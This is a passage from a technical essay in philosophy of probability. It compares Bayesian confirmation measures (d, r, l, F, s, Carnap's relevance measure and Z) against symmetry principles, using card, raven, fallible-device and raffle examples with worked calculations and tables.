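Every relevance measure satisfies these equations at least in sign. If E raises the probability of H, then ¬E lowers it, E lowers the probability of ¬H, and H raises the probability of E. The signs alone can matter in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes a case discussed by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A child says that her father has abused her, and a forensic psychiatrist counts this as evidence of his guilt. If she had not said so, the psychiatrist would have counted that as evidence of guilt too, on the theory that violence had silenced her. On any relevance measure, at most one of the two can be evidence of guilt. The symmetries also require the amounts to be equal.

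The four equations are also connected. Given commutativity, evidence symmetry follows from hypothesis symmetry. Swap H and E, negate E while it is in the place of the hypothesis, and swap back:

c(H, E) = c(E, H) = −c(¬E, H) = −c(H, ¬E).

A similar argument derives hypothesis symmetry from evidence symmetry. And if both of these hold, total symmetry follows without commutativity, because the two minus signs cancel:

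c(H, E) = −c(¬H, E) = c(¬H, ¬E).

So anyone who accepts hypothesis symmetry and finds an exception to evidence symmetry must also reject commutativity and total symmetry. Because hypothesis symmetry is the one they are least able to prove, Eells and Fitelson instead argue against each of the other three directly.

### The seven of spades

Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck. Let H be the hypothesis that the card is black and E the evidence that it is the seven of spades. The prior of H is 1/2. If E is true, the card is certainly black, so d is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. If E is false, 51 cards remain and 25 of them are black, so for ¬E

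d = 25/51 − 1/2 = −1/102.

In the other direction, learning that the card is black raises the probability of the seven of spades from 1/52 to 1/26, so H supports E to a degree of only 1/52.

F gives different numbers but the same pattern. The probability of E is 1/26 if the card is black and 0 if it is red, so F is 1. The probability of ¬E is 25/26 if the card is black and 1 if it is red, which gives

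F = (25/26 − 1) / (25/26 + 1) = −1/51.

To calculate the support that H gives to E, we need the probability that the card is black given that it is the seven of spades, which is 1, and given that it is not, which is 25/51. F is then (1 − 25/51)/(1 + 25/51) = 13/38, or about .34.

Eells and Fitelson think we can see without these calculations that drawing the seven of spades is strong evidence that the card is black, while drawing some other card is almost no evidence about colour. Evidence symmetry would make the two equally strong. Total symmetry would make "not the seven of spades" as good a reason to expect a red card as "seven of spades" is to expect a black one. Commutativity would require "black" to support "seven of spades" as strongly as "seven of spades" supports "black", although the odds are 25 to 1 against a black card being the seven of spades, and the seven of spades is certain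 to be black.

The size of the difference under d is no accident. Because the prior of H is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), the two changes have to balance:

P(E) × d(H, E) = −P(¬E) × d(H, ¬E).

The seven of spades is 51 times less probable than its absence, so it has to change the probability of H 51 times as much, by 1/2 compared with 1/102. Unless E is irrelevant to H, d therefore obeys evidence symmetry only when E has a probability of 1/2, and it gives E's support for H the same value as H's support for E only when E and H have the same prior.

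### Ravens and fallible witnesses

The paper's other example concerns the hypothesis that all ravens are black, after years of research have made it almost certain. We pick a new object and learn that it isn't a non-black raven. It might be a black raven, a white shoe or a lump of coal. On the usual assumptions, this result supports the hypothesis very slightly, because we already expected it, whereas a non-black raven would refute the hypothesis.

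Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis has a prior of .99, and that if it is false, one object in 10,000 is a non-black raven. Learning that an object is not a non-black raven raises the probability of the hypothesis by about one in a million, while learning that it is one lowers the probability by .99. F is about .00005 in the first case and −1 in the second. But s is .99 and −.99, so under s the shoe is very strong evidence for the hypothesis.

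The example relies on a theory of ravens that goes back to Hempel and leads to a well-known paradox. Eells and Fitelson don't endorse the theory, and they recommend the card example to anyone who doubts it.

Both examples involve certainty, since the seven of spades proves that the card is black and a white raven proves that not all ravens are black. To show that the asymmetry does not come only from comparing a proof with something weaker, Eells and Fitelson replace the evidence with the report of a very reliable but fallible assistant.

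Suppose the assistant says whether the card is the seven of spades and is right 99% of the time, whatever the card is. The probability of the report "seven of spades" is about .048 if the card is black and .01 if it is red. The report therefore raises the probability of a black card from .50 to .83, and the opposite report lowers it to .49.

| | d | F |
|---|---|---|
| The report "seven of spades" as evidence for "black" | .33 | .65 |
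| The report "not the seven of spades" as evidence for "black" | −.01 | −.02 |
| "Black" as evidence for the report "seven of spades" | .02 | .26 |

No proposition in this example entails another, but the scores are still far from symmetrical. The balance equation explains why, at least for d. The assistant rarely reports a seven of spades, so that report has to change the probability much more than the usual report does.

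### Where the credence goes

There is no equally vivid example in favour of hypothesis symmetry, so Eells and Fitelson argue for it in general terms. Exactly one of H and ¬H is true, and there is "only so much credence to pass around" between them, so any credence H gains must come from ¬H. They have found no counterexamples, but they don't regard this argument, or Kemeny and Oppenheim's similar reasons, as definitive.

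John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that an argument is always as near to proving a proposition as to disproving its contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in its discussion of absolute confirmation, where the remark is plainly true. If the posterior probability of H is .9, that of ¬H is .1, and each is .1 away from certainty. It is less obvious that the same should hold for support.

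A defender of r will agree that H gains as much probability as ¬H loses, but deny that support is the amount gained. Suppose that evidence raises the probability of H from .9 to .99, so that the probability of ¬H falls from .1 to .01. Both change by .09, but H becomes only 1.1 times as probable as before, while ¬H becomes a tenth as probable. If support is the factor by which a probability changes, as it is under r, then the evidence should support H less strongly than it counts against ¬H. The argument about credence assumes that we measure support by subtraction, or by something that behaves like subtraction.

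Taken literally, it therefore fits d better than l. With only two hypotheses the difference is hard to see, because the logarithms of the odds of H and of ¬H always add up to zero, so whatever one gains the other loses. With three hypotheses it becomes obvious. Suppose that a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and that a rash is more common in some of them than in others (the numbers are invented):

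| Disease | Prior | Probability of a rash | Posterior after a rash | d | Likelihood ratio | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .90 | .24 | .14 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| B | .40 | .40 | .43 | .03 | 1.12 | .11 |
| C | .50 | .25 | .33 | −.17 | .50 | −.69 |

The values of d add up to zero, because A and B together have gained exactly the credence that C has lost. The values of l add up to .46. If support consisted in redistributing a fixed total of credence, its values should add up to zero for three diseases as well as for two.

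A defender of l has a different, good reason to accept hypothesis symmetry. The measure compares how well H and ¬H predict the evidence, so if the evidence favours H over ¬H by three to one, it disfavours ¬H by the same ratio. This reason doesn't depend on the credences in H and ¬H summing to one.

Whether a measure satisfies hypothesis symmetry also depends on its scale, so two measures can rank all cases identically although only one satisfies it. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi mention a measure equal to the likelihood ratio minus 1 in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (2010). It ranks all cases exactly as l and F do, but when the likelihood ratio is 3, it gives 2 for H and −2/3 for ¬H, where symmetry requires −2.

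To avoid this problem, they state a version that concerns only rankings. If the evidence supports one hypothesis more than another, it must count more strongly against the negation of the first than against the negation of the second. d and l meet this condition, but r still doesn't. For example, evidence might raise the probability of one hypothesis from .9 to .99 and that of another from .1 to .2. Under r, the second hypothesis gets more support, since its probability doubles. But r also makes the evidence count far more strongly against the negation of the first, which falls from .1 to .01, than against the negation of the second, which falls only from .9 to .8.

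### The verdicts

Eells and Fitelson apply the four symmetries to five measures. Scores for the card example supply all the counterexamples they need. F is added here for comparison with l:

| Measure | E for H | ¬E for H | H for E | E for ¬H | ¬E for ¬H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1/2 | −1/102 | 1/52 | −1/2 | 1/102 |
| s | 26/51 | −26/51 | 1/26 | −26/51 | 26/51 |
| r | log 2 | log (50/51) | log 2 | −∞ | log (52/51) |
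| Carnap's relevance measure | 1/104 | −1/104 | 1/104 | −1/104 | 1/104 |
| l | +∞ | log (25/26) | log (51/25) | −∞ | log (26/25) |
| F | 1 | −1/51 | 13/38 | −1 | 1/51 |

The next table shows which measures satisfy each symmetry in every case. The last column shows whether Eells and Fitelson think a measure should do so.

| Symmetry | Measures that satisfy it | Measures that violate it | Should it hold? |
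|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence symmetry | s, Carnap's relevance measure | d, r, l, F | no |
| Hypothesis symmetry | d, s, l, F, Carnap's relevance measure | r | yes |
| Commutativity | r, Carnap's relevance measure | d, s, l, F | no |
| Total symmetry | s, Carnap's relevance measure | d, r, l, F | no |

Each violation follows from the card scores. For example, r violates hypothesis symmetry because it gives the seven of spades a score of log 2 as evidence that the card is black but −∞ as evidence that it is red.

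Showing that a measure satisfies a symmetry in every case takes a proof, but the proofs are short. Hypothesis symmetry holds for d because

P(¬H|E) − P(¬H) = [1 − P(H|E)] − [1 − P(H)] = −[P(H|E) − P(H)].

The same proof works for s, with P(H|¬E) in place of P(H) and P(¬H|¬E) in place of P(¬H). For l and F, exchanging H and ¬H exchanges the two likelihoods, which reverses the sign of each measure.

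The measure s satisfies evidence symmetry because exchanging E and ¬E reverses the subtraction in P(H|E) − P(H|¬E). It also satisfies hypothesis symmetry, and the two together imply total symmetry.

Commutativity holds for r because

P(H|E)/P(H) = P(H and E) / [P(H)P(E)],

and the right-hand side stays the same when H and E trade places. So does Carnap's relevance measure, P(H and E) − P(H)P(E). If we replace H by ¬H in Carnap's measure, we get

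[P(E) − P(H and E)] − [P(E) − P(H)P(E)],

which is the original with its sign reversed. It therefore satisfies commutativity and hypothesis symmetry, and the other two follow.

Only d and l give the right answer for every symmetry, and F passes along with l. The measure s is excluded because it satisfies evidence symmetry, r because it is commutative, and Carnap's measure for both reasons. None of these exclusions depends on hypothesis symmetry, so the weakness of the argument for it matters little. Eells and Fitelson also use evidence symmetry to exclude Nozick's P(E|H) − P(E|¬H) and Mortimer's P(E|H) − P(E). They exclude P(E|H)/P(E), which Theo Kuipers used in 2000, because it is commutative.

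The case against s needs one repair because evidence symmetry, like hypothesis symmetry, depends on the scale. A defender of s could switch to e^s − 1, which ranks all cases in the same order but scores the seven of spades at .66 and its absence at −.40. The new measure violates evidence symmetry, as Eells and Fitelson require, but differs from s only in scale.

Changing the scale of s can't rid it of total symmetry because, as Crupi and colleagues observe, symmetries that equate two scores of the same sign depend only on rankings. On s and every measure ordinally equivalent to it, "not the seven of spades" supports a red card exactly as much as the seven of spades supports a black one. Eells and Fitelson include total symmetry only to "round out the list", but it gives a firmer reason to exclude s than evidence symmetry does.

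### Does the test assume its result?

Eells and Fitelson intend their examples to convince readers who have no particular measure in mind. For evidence symmetry, they largely succeed. The measures d, r and l differ in many ways, but on all three the seven of spades supports H much more strongly than its absence counts against H. This judgment assumes only that we should compare H's probability given the evidence with its probability before the evidence.

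A defender of s rejects this. The measure s compares the probability of a black card if the card is the seven of spades, which is 1, with the probability if it is not, which is 25/51. The gap is 26/51 whichever case we start from. This is a sensible measure of how much the probability of a black card depends on whether the card is the seven of spades. Eells and Fitelson also assume that nobody knows E yet, which leaves out the problem of old evidence that s was meant to solve.

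But if the question is how strongly a known card supports "black", s has the same problem as it did with the murder weapon in the forest. It gives "a spade" a score of 2/3 and "the seven of spades" only 26/51, though either would prove that the card is black.

The argument against commutativity is less neutral. A defender of r can point out that learning "seven of spades" doubles the probability of "black", from 1/2 to 1, and learning "black" doubles the probability of "seven of spades", from 1/52 to 1/26. If support is the factor by which a probability rises, each should support the other to the same degree. Fitelson's complaint that the examples of Sober and Schlesinger beg the question applies here too.

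The card example is still a problem for r because one of the two doublings makes its hypothesis certain, while the other leaves its hypothesis very improbable. The same problem arises with the fair die, where r gives "six" and "even" equal support from an even roll. It is milder with the fallible assistant, where the report and a black card each make the other 1.65 times as probable and neither becomes certain. Someone who already accepts r can tolerate that, but most people in the field don't accept r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to it, and cites the symmetry test among them.

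### Carnap's defence of symmetry

Crupi and colleagues note that the four symmetries were originally Carnap's. He proved in *Logical Foundations of Probability* that his relevance measure satisfies all of them, and he considered this an advantage. According to Eells and Fitelson, he had two reasons. He was mainly interested in a relation of relevance that is itself completely symmetrical, since E is relevant to H exactly when H is relevant to E, and he wanted a measure with the same symmetry. He also found his measure more convenient than its rivals, presumably because symmetry makes the mathematics easier.

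The balance equation shows how his measure becomes symmetrical. It equals d × P(E), so it weights each possible change in the probability of H by how likely that change is. The seven of spades has a large effect and a small chance of turning up, and its absence has a small effect and a large chance. The products are

1/2 × 1/52 = 1/104 and −1/102 × 51/52 = −1/104.

Statisticians call this quantity a covariance, and the covariance of height and weight is the same as that of weight and height. Someone who wants to measure the mutual dependence of two claims can therefore reasonably insist on commutativity. Eells and Fitelson accept that these symmetries may be desirable in such a measure, but they find it unclear whether Carnap meant to recommend his measure for degrees of support. He seems to have thought that d agreed with intuition when applied to confirmation, despite its lack of symmetry.

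Later work has given Carnap's measure a use of this kind. Epistemologists who study coherence, or how well a set of beliefs fits together, want a number that doesn't depend on which belief comes first. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the beliefs are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two beliefs this is P(H|E)/P(H), the ratio behind r. *Carnap's Relevance Measure as a Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (Koscholke 2017) compares Carnap's measure with Shogenji's. The two measures don't always rank cases alike, but they satisfy and violate the same conditions of adequacy, correlate strongly in a computer simulation and perform similarly on standard test cases.

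So commutativity is a virtue in a measure of coherence but a fault in a measure of evidential support. A detective who asks how strongly a fingerprint supports a suspect's guilt isn't asking how strongly his guilt would support the presence of the fingerprint. The card example is therefore a convincing objection to Carnap's measure as a measure of support, but no objection to it as a measure of coherence.

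### Why both d and l pass

The test is easy to pass, because three of the four desired answers are "no" and a single exception to a symmetry is enough for a "no". The average of d and F passes, for example, though there is no other reason to use it. The Z measure, which wasn't among the five that Eells and Fitelson tabulated, also passes.

The measures d and l also violate evidence symmetry in different cases, a difference that Eells and Fitelson's test doesn't examine. Consider a medical test that is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A positive result has an F of .8 and a negative result has an F of −.8, however common the disease is. If 10% of people have it, a positive result raises its probability from .10 to .50, while a negative result lowers it to about .01. The d scores are therefore .40 and −.09.

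Someone judging the test will probably say that the two results should be equally strong, while someone judging what the patient should now believe will probably disagree. This is the old dispute about whether support should depend on the prior. It doesn't have to be settled here, because both measures violate evidence symmetry as a general rule and so give the desired answer.

The four symmetries can't decide between d and l, but other axioms separate them. Modularity, the earlier condition on independent evidence, leads to l. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a corresponding axiom for d: if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" should get more support than A alone exactly when the evidence supports B. In the example of the rash, B gains a little probability, so d rises from .14 for A to .17 for "A or B". But the likelihood ratio falls from 2.84 to 2, because the rash is much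 less likely if B is true than if A is.

A later symmetry condition does count against d. Koscholke (2018), in *A weak symmetry condition for probabilistic measures of confirmation*, starts from the idea that for every value a measure can take, some E and H should support or count against each other to exactly that degree. F meets this condition, since two propositions with priors of 1/2 can have any F from −1 to 1 in both directions. But d fails it for values below −1/2. For example, evidence that refutes a hypothesis with a prior of .9 has a d of −.9. That evidence can't have had a prior above .1, so the hypothesis can lower its probability by at most .1.

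The measures do differ here, but this is only a weak objection to d. Two highly probable propositions must often be true together, so they can't strongly count against each other. A defender of d therefore has no reason to expect a symmetrical case for every value.

Crupi and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that the examples used against commutativity all involve evidence that supports a hypothesis. Commutativity looks much more plausible when evidence counts against a hypothesis. If a card is an ace, it can't be a face card, and if it is a face card, it can't be an ace. It is hard to see why one refutation should be stronger than the other. F gives −1 in both directions, but d gives −3/13 when the ace is the evidence and −1/13 when the face card is. F loses this advantage when the two propositions make each other less probable without ruling each other out, because its scores are then usually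 unequal too. Crupi and colleagues then considered all seven ways of negating and swapping E and H, and treated support and counter-support separately.

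## Support as partial entailment: the Z measure and seven symmetries

Carnap wanted inductive logic to extend deductive logic, with entailment and refutation at the two ends of a scale and ordinary evidence between them. In 2007, Crupi and colleagues turned this idea into two principles for measures of support. Of the measures they examined, only Z satisfies both.

Both principles start from the coarse scale that deductive logic provides. Let v be 1 if E entails H, −1 if E refutes H, and 0 otherwise. On this scale, fingerprints and a horoscope both score 0, because neither proves or disproves that a suspect committed a burglary.

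### Every proof above everything else

The *ranking principle* is that whenever v is higher for one pair of evidence and hypothesis than for another, support must be higher too. So entailments must rank above all other pairs, and refutations must rank below all other pairs.

The measure d can assign more support to a hypothesis that the evidence doesn't entail than to one that it does. On a roll of a fair die, "two" entails "two or more" and raises its probability from 5/6 to 1, so d is 1/6. "One or two" doesn't entail "one", but d is 1/3 because the probability of "one" rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

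| Measure | "Two" as evidence for "two or more" | "One or two" as evidence for "one" |
|---|---|---|
| d | .17 | .33 |
| P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | 1.2 | 3 |
| s | .20 | .50 |
| Carnap's relevance measure | .03 | .11 |
| F | 1 | .67 |

The first four measures all give the proof a lower score. The measure d does so because "two or more" was already so probable. F passes in every case, because it equals 1 only if P(E|¬H) is zero, meaning E can't be true unless H is, and it equals −1 only if P(E|H) is zero.

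The ranking principle differs from logicality, which requires every proof to get the highest possible score. Theo Kuipers argued in 2000 that the most support a hypothesis can receive should depend on how probable it was to begin with, as Crupi and colleagues note in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*. His view conflicts with logicality but not with the ranking principle, because a measure could score the proof of an initially improbable hypothesis above the proof of a probable one and still place both above all weaker evidence.

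### The share of the distance to certainty

In the 1620s, some Florentine gentlemen consulted Galileo about a horse worth a hundred crowns, which one person had valued at ten crowns and another at a thousand. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini thought the higher estimate was worse, because it was off by 900 crowns instead of 90. Galileo thought the two were equally bad, because each was off by a factor of ten. Crupi and colleagues use the story to explain the intuitions behind d, which takes a difference as Nozzolini did, and r, which takes a ratio as Galileo did.

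But prices have no upper limit, and probabilities do. We can therefore also ask how much of the distance to certainty the evidence has covered. If E entails H, the probability of H rises by 1 − P(H), and if E refutes H, it falls by P(H). Dividing d by the largest change possible in its direction gives

Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)] if E supports H,

Z = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(H) if E counts against H.

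If E makes no difference, Z is zero. If the probability rises from .70 to .98, it covers .28 of the remaining .30, so Z is .93. If it falls from .70 to .14, it covers .56 of the possible .70, so Z is −.80. Every proof scores 1, every refutation scores −1, and every other case scores strictly between them, so Z satisfies the ranking principle. In the die example, Z is 1 for the proof and .40 for the other case.

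Crupi and colleagues also show that six other measures become Z if we divide them in the same way by the values they take for entailment and refutation. The reason is that each of the seven is d multiplied by something that depends only on P(H) and P(E):

| Measure | What multiplies d |
|---|---|
| d | 1 |
| s | 1/P(¬E) |
| Carnap's relevance measure | P(E) |
| P(H\|E)/P(H) − 1 | 1/P(H) |
| 1 − P(¬H\|E)/P(¬H) | 1/P(¬H) |
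| Mortimer's P(E\|H) − P(E) | P(E)/P(H) |
| Nozick's P(E\|H) − P(E\|¬H) | P(E)/[P(H)P(¬H)] |

For example, s equals d/P(¬E), and when E entails H, it equals P(¬H)/P(¬E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(¬E) and leaves d/P(¬H), which is Z. The same division gives Z in every row.

The result is weaker evidence for Z than seven independent routes to the same formula would be, because all seven measures contain d and the division removes everything else in them. The result also depends on the scale. The fourth row is the ratio minus 1. If we instead take the ratio's logarithm, as r does, and divide by the logarithm's largest possible value, a rise in probability from .10 to .50 scores .70, while Z is .44. F already runs from −1 to 1, so dividing it by its extreme values leaves it unchanged.

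The formula for Z is older. Nicholas Rescher noticed it in 1958 and drew its graph, but his own conditions led him to prefer Z × P(E). That product violates the ranking principle, because it gives a proof a score of only P(E). The seven of spades, which proves that a card is black, would score 1/52. In 1975, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan proposed Z under the name "certainty factor", and builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, adopted it.

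### Fourteen verdicts from deductive logic

Eells and Fitelson used four symmetries to test measures and judged each symmetry by example. Negating the evidence, negating the hypothesis, swapping the two, or combining these changes gives seven possible symmetries. Under the *symmetry principle* of Crupi and colleagues, each of the seven should hold for support, or for counter-support, exactly when it holds for v in such cases.

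| Symmetry | c(H, E) equals | For support | For counter-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence symmetry | −c(H, ¬E) | no | no |
| Hypothesis symmetry | −c(¬H, E) | yes | yes |
| Total symmetry | c(¬H, ¬E) | no | no |
| Commutativity | c(E, H) | no | yes |
| Contraposition | c(¬E, ¬H) | yes | no |
| Swap, then negate the new hypothesis | −c(¬E, H) | no | yes |
| Swap, then negate the new evidence | −c(E, ¬H) | yes | no |

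Commutativity should fail for support, because entailment can hold in one direction only. If a card is a jack, it must be a face card, but a face card has only a one in three chance of being a jack. Under Z, "jack" supports "face card" to degree 1, while "face card" supports "jack" to degree .28. Commutativity should hold for counter-support, because refutation always runs both ways. "Ace" and "face card" refute each other, so Z is −1 in both directions.

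Contraposition, by contrast, preserves entailment but not refutation. "Jack" entails "face card", and "not a face card" entails "not a jack". But although "ace" refutes "face card", "not a face card" doesn't refute "not an ace", since the card could be a six.

Eells and Fitelson had found no vivid example for hypothesis symmetry, but the principle also gives a reason to accept it: E entails H exactly when E refutes ¬H.

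Ten of the fourteen verdicts follow from the other four, which are that hypothesis symmetry holds for both support and counter-support, and that commutativity holds for counter-support but not for support. For instance, if E supports H, then E counts against ¬H, and

c(H, E) = −c(¬H, E) = −c(E, ¬H) = c(¬E, ¬H),

which is contraposition. The first and last steps use hypothesis symmetry, and the middle step uses commutativity for counter-support.

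Z is commutative for counter-support because

Z = P(H|E)/P(H) − 1 = P(H and E)/[P(H)P(E)] − 1

whenever E counts against H, and the last expression stays the same if H and E trade places. For counter-support, then, Z ranks cases exactly as r does. For support, it does so with ¬H in place of H:

Z = 1 − P(¬H and E)/[P(¬H)P(E)].

None of the eight other measures that Crupi and colleagues examine, including F, satisfies the whole symmetry principle. Crupi and Tentori proved a stronger result in 2013, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Among measures that meet two of the earlier axioms, formality and agreement with the posterior, only Z and its increasing functions satisfy both contraposition for support and commutativity for counter-support. (Michael Schippers found an error in the published proof, and Crupi posted a corrected version.)

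For relevance measures, the two axioms make support depend only on the prior and posterior of H, or equivalently on P(H) and the ratio R = P(H|E)/P(H). Suppose that E counts against H. Swapping H and E leaves R unchanged but replaces the prior P(H) with P(E). Commutativity requires the same score after the swap, so a hypothesis with prior P(H) and one with prior P(E) must get equal scores when R is the same. We can link any two priors in this way by choosing a sufficiently improbable E, so the score depends only on R. When E supports H, contraposition similarly makes the score depend only on the ratio P(¬H|E)/P(¬H). Z is built from these two ratios.

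### Two fallible devices

With real cards, F is also −1 in both directions for "ace" and "face card". To separate F from Z, Crupi and colleagues replace the cards with the reports of two fallible devices. One reports whether a card is an ace and the other whether it is a face card, and each is right 95% of the time, whatever the card is. They then ask how strongly the report "ace" counts against the hypothesis that the other device reports "face card", and how strongly "face card" counts against "ace".

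Assume that the devices' errors are independent. The first device reports "ace" with probability

(1/13 × .95) + (12/13 × .05) = .119,

and a similar calculation gives .258 for "face card" from the second. For both reports to occur, at least one device must be wrong. If the card is an ace or a face card, exactly one must be wrong, which has a probability of .95 × .05, or .0475. If it is any other card, both must be wrong, which has a probability of .0025. The two reports therefore occur together with probability

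(4/13 × .0475) + (9/13 × .0025) = .0163.

If the reports were unrelated, they would occur together with probability .119 × .258, or .0307. The actual probability is 53% of that, so Z is −.47 whichever report is treated as the evidence.

A third device, equally accurate, reports whether the card is a jack. The table gives the scores for both pairs of reports.

| Evidence | Hypothesis | d | F | Z |
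|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report "jack" | Report "face card" | .40 | .70 | .54 |
| Report "face card" | Report "jack" | .19 | .53 | .21 |
| Report "ace" | Report "face card" | −.12 | −.37 | −.47 |
| Report "face card" | Report "ace" | −.06 | −.33 | −.47 |

Crupi and colleagues think it is clear on reflection that "jack" supports "face card" more than "face card" supports "jack". All three measures in the table give this result, but r doesn't. For the other pair, they see no reason why either report should count more strongly against the other, since the only relevant fact seems to be that the two are almost incompatible. Yet d and F give unequal scores, and so do the measures of Mortimer and Nozick, but in the opposite order. For anyone who finds the devices too artificial, Crupi and colleagues suggest medical tests for two diseases that a patient can't have at once.

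The example illustrates what Z measures better than it shows that F is wrong. By F, the report "ace" divides the odds of "face card" by about 2.2, while "face card" divides the odds of "ace" by 2.0. Both figures are correct as statements about odds, and few people have intuitions precise enough to tell them that the difference between −.37 and −.33 is a mistake.

### The part played by the prior

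F and Z always agree when P(H) = 1/2. In that case 1 − P(H) and P(H) are both 1/2, so both lines of the definition give

Z = [P(H|E) − 1/2] / (1/2) = 2P(H|E) − 1.

When H and ¬H have equal priors, F is the posterior of H minus the posterior of ¬H:

F = P(H|E) − [1 − P(H|E)] = 2P(H|E) − 1.

Every disagreement between them therefore involves some other prior. If E supports H and the likelihood ratio is L, then

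F = (L − 1) / (L + 1),

Z = (L − 1) / [L + P(¬H)/P(H)].

Z has the prior odds against H where F has a 1. Those odds are large when H is improbable, which makes Z lower than F, and small when H is probable, which makes Z higher. For counter-support, Z is instead further from zero than F when H is improbable and closer when H is probable. It is therefore further from zero for the reports "ace" and "face card", both of which have priors well below 1/2.

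The effect on rankings can be drastic. Consider again the four made-up cases that separate the measures:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and posterior | .02 to .32 | .15 to .48 | .50 to .75 | .70 to .98 |
| F | .92 | .68 | .50 | .91 |
| Z | .31 | .39 | .50 | .93 |

Case 1, the long shot, ranks first by F and last by Z. The evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 23 but raises its probability less than a third of the way to certainty.

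Z and the likelihood ratio both give awkward results for very improbable hypotheses. In Schlesinger's example, Z ranks the glider above the aircraft, which can seem wrong to people who give weight to a ten-million-fold increase. But the likelihood ratio ranks a rise from almost nothing to .01 above a rise from .01 to .99, as Roche pointed out. Z scores these rises at .01 and .99, and Roche finds that it meets the conditions for relative distance from the prior. Someone who wants to know how close the evidence comes to settling the matter should prefer Z here. For someone comparing the reliability of two tests, Z's dependence on the prior is as much a drawback as d's.

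### Why should support copy entailment?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Z as a serious candidate alongside d and l. It also cites Fitelson (2021), *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z*, which presents what Fitelson calls a serious problem. The symmetry principle itself is open to a more basic doubt.

The "no" verdicts need little defence, since one exception refutes a general equation and the card examples provide exceptions. The "yes" verdicts are much harder to justify because they go beyond deductive logic, which establishes only that if E refutes H, then H refutes E. The symmetry principle also requires equal scores in both directions for every weaker degree of counter-support, although v is 0 in all those cases. Crupi and colleagues acknowledge that their principle may seem better suited to rejecting symmetries than to requiring them. They rely on having found no counterexamples,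 and on cases like the two devices.

Glass and McCartney reply that the likelihood ratio already obeys the symmetries in the extreme cases, such as when E refutes H, and that this is arguably enough for a generalization of entailment. The example of the devices supports their reply. If each device is right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, F is −.974 in one direction and −.969 in the other, and the difference disappears as the error rates approach zero. F therefore has the right symmetry at the ends of the scale and approaches it smoothly. Rejecting F requires the further premise that the symmetry also holds exactly between the extremes, which doesn't follow from deductive logic.

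It is also unclear which feature of entailment to extend. Mura (2008) distinguishes two ideas of entailment, one of which is that the premises already contain the information in the conclusion. The two ideas coincide for every deductive inference but differ for partial entailment. Mura argues that inductive probability fits the other idea and conflicts with the one about information. Two people who want to extend deductive logic can therefore arrive at different quantities. Carnap's P(H|E) also gives every entailment the maximum value and every refutation the minimum, even though it doesn't measure incremental support.

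One could also stop modelling support on deductive logic. Douven (2021), in *Tracking Confirmation*, starts from the idea that evidence should help us tell truth from falsehood, and uses computer simulations to test the measures against that standard.

### Why two rules instead of one?

Z follows a single rule, although commutativity holds for counter-support and fails for support. Z measures how close the evidence comes to excluding whichever of H and ¬H it counts against. Exclusion is mutual, so E and H can be swapped when E counts against H. E entails H exactly when it excludes ¬H, so when E supports H, Z measures how close E comes to excluding ¬H. In that case E can be swapped with ¬H but not, in general, with H.

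But the single rule has an awkward consequence. In an earlier example, E had a probability of .5, and two hypotheses with priors of .5 and .2 each gave it a probability of .8. Under Z, E supports the first hypothesis to degree .60 and the second to degree .15. Now suppose E is false. Each hypothesis gave ¬E a probability of .2, and Z is −.60 for both. The values of F still differ, at −.60 and −.48, because ¬E was more probable if the first hypothesis was false (.8) than if the second was (.575). Glass and McCartney find it strange that this difference should matter for support but not for counter-support.

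A defender of Z can answer with a case in which ignoring that difference is an advantage. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, extend the problem of tacked-on claims to hypotheses that the evidence counts against. Suppose that H has a prior of .2, and that the evidence has a probability of .1 given H and .5 overall. We then add to H the irrelevant claim that a certain ticket will win a 100-ticket raffle.

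| | H | H and the raffle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | .2 | .002 |
| Posterior | .04 | .0004 |
| d | −.16 | −.0016 |
| F | −.71 | −.67 |
| Z | −.80 | −.80 |

Under d, a theorist whose hypothesis has just failed a test could make the failure look a hundred times milder by adding an irrelevant claim about a raffle. Under F the failure would look slightly milder, and under Z it would look the same. When the evidence supports H, adding the raffle claim reduces Z, as it should. If the probability of H rises from .2 to .4, Z is .25 for H alone and .002 for the conjunction. Z thus doesn't reward irrelevant additions in either case, which is a real advantage over d and a slight one over F.

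### Evidence that points both ways

Z violates modularity, the earlier condition that learning one independent item of evidence shouldn't change the support from another. When two such items raised a hypothesis's probability from .50 to .75 and then to .90, Z was .5 for the first and .6 for the second.

Additivity can be partly recovered. Evidence that supports H multiplies the probability that H is false by 1 − Z. The first item leaves .5 of that probability and the second leaves .4 of the remainder, so together they leave .2, and the probability of H has risen .8 of the way from .50 to 1. Because these factors of 1 − Z multiply, their logarithms add. A similar calculation works for two items that both count against H. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites work by Milne, measures of this kind can be additive only when both items support H or both count against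 it.

Mixed evidence causes more trouble for Z. If one report raises the probability of H from .50 to .75 and another returns it to .50, their Z scores are .5 and −.33. If the probability instead rises from .90 to .95 and returns to .90, the scores are .5 and −.05. Under d, r and l, the scores for two steps that return H to its starting probability always cancel. No change of scale could make them always cancel under Z, because .5 would have to cancel both −.33 and −.05.

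There is a still stronger result. Suppose that E₁ supports H, that E₂ counts against it, and that each has the same Z whether or not we have learned the other. Let x be the prior of H. E₁ multiplies the probability of ¬H by some factor a, and E₂ multiplies the probability of H by some factor b, both below 1. If we learn E₁ first, H ends with a probability of

b[1 − a(1 − x)] = b − ab + abx.

If we learn E₂ first, H ends with a probability of

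1 − a(1 − bx) = 1 − a + abx.

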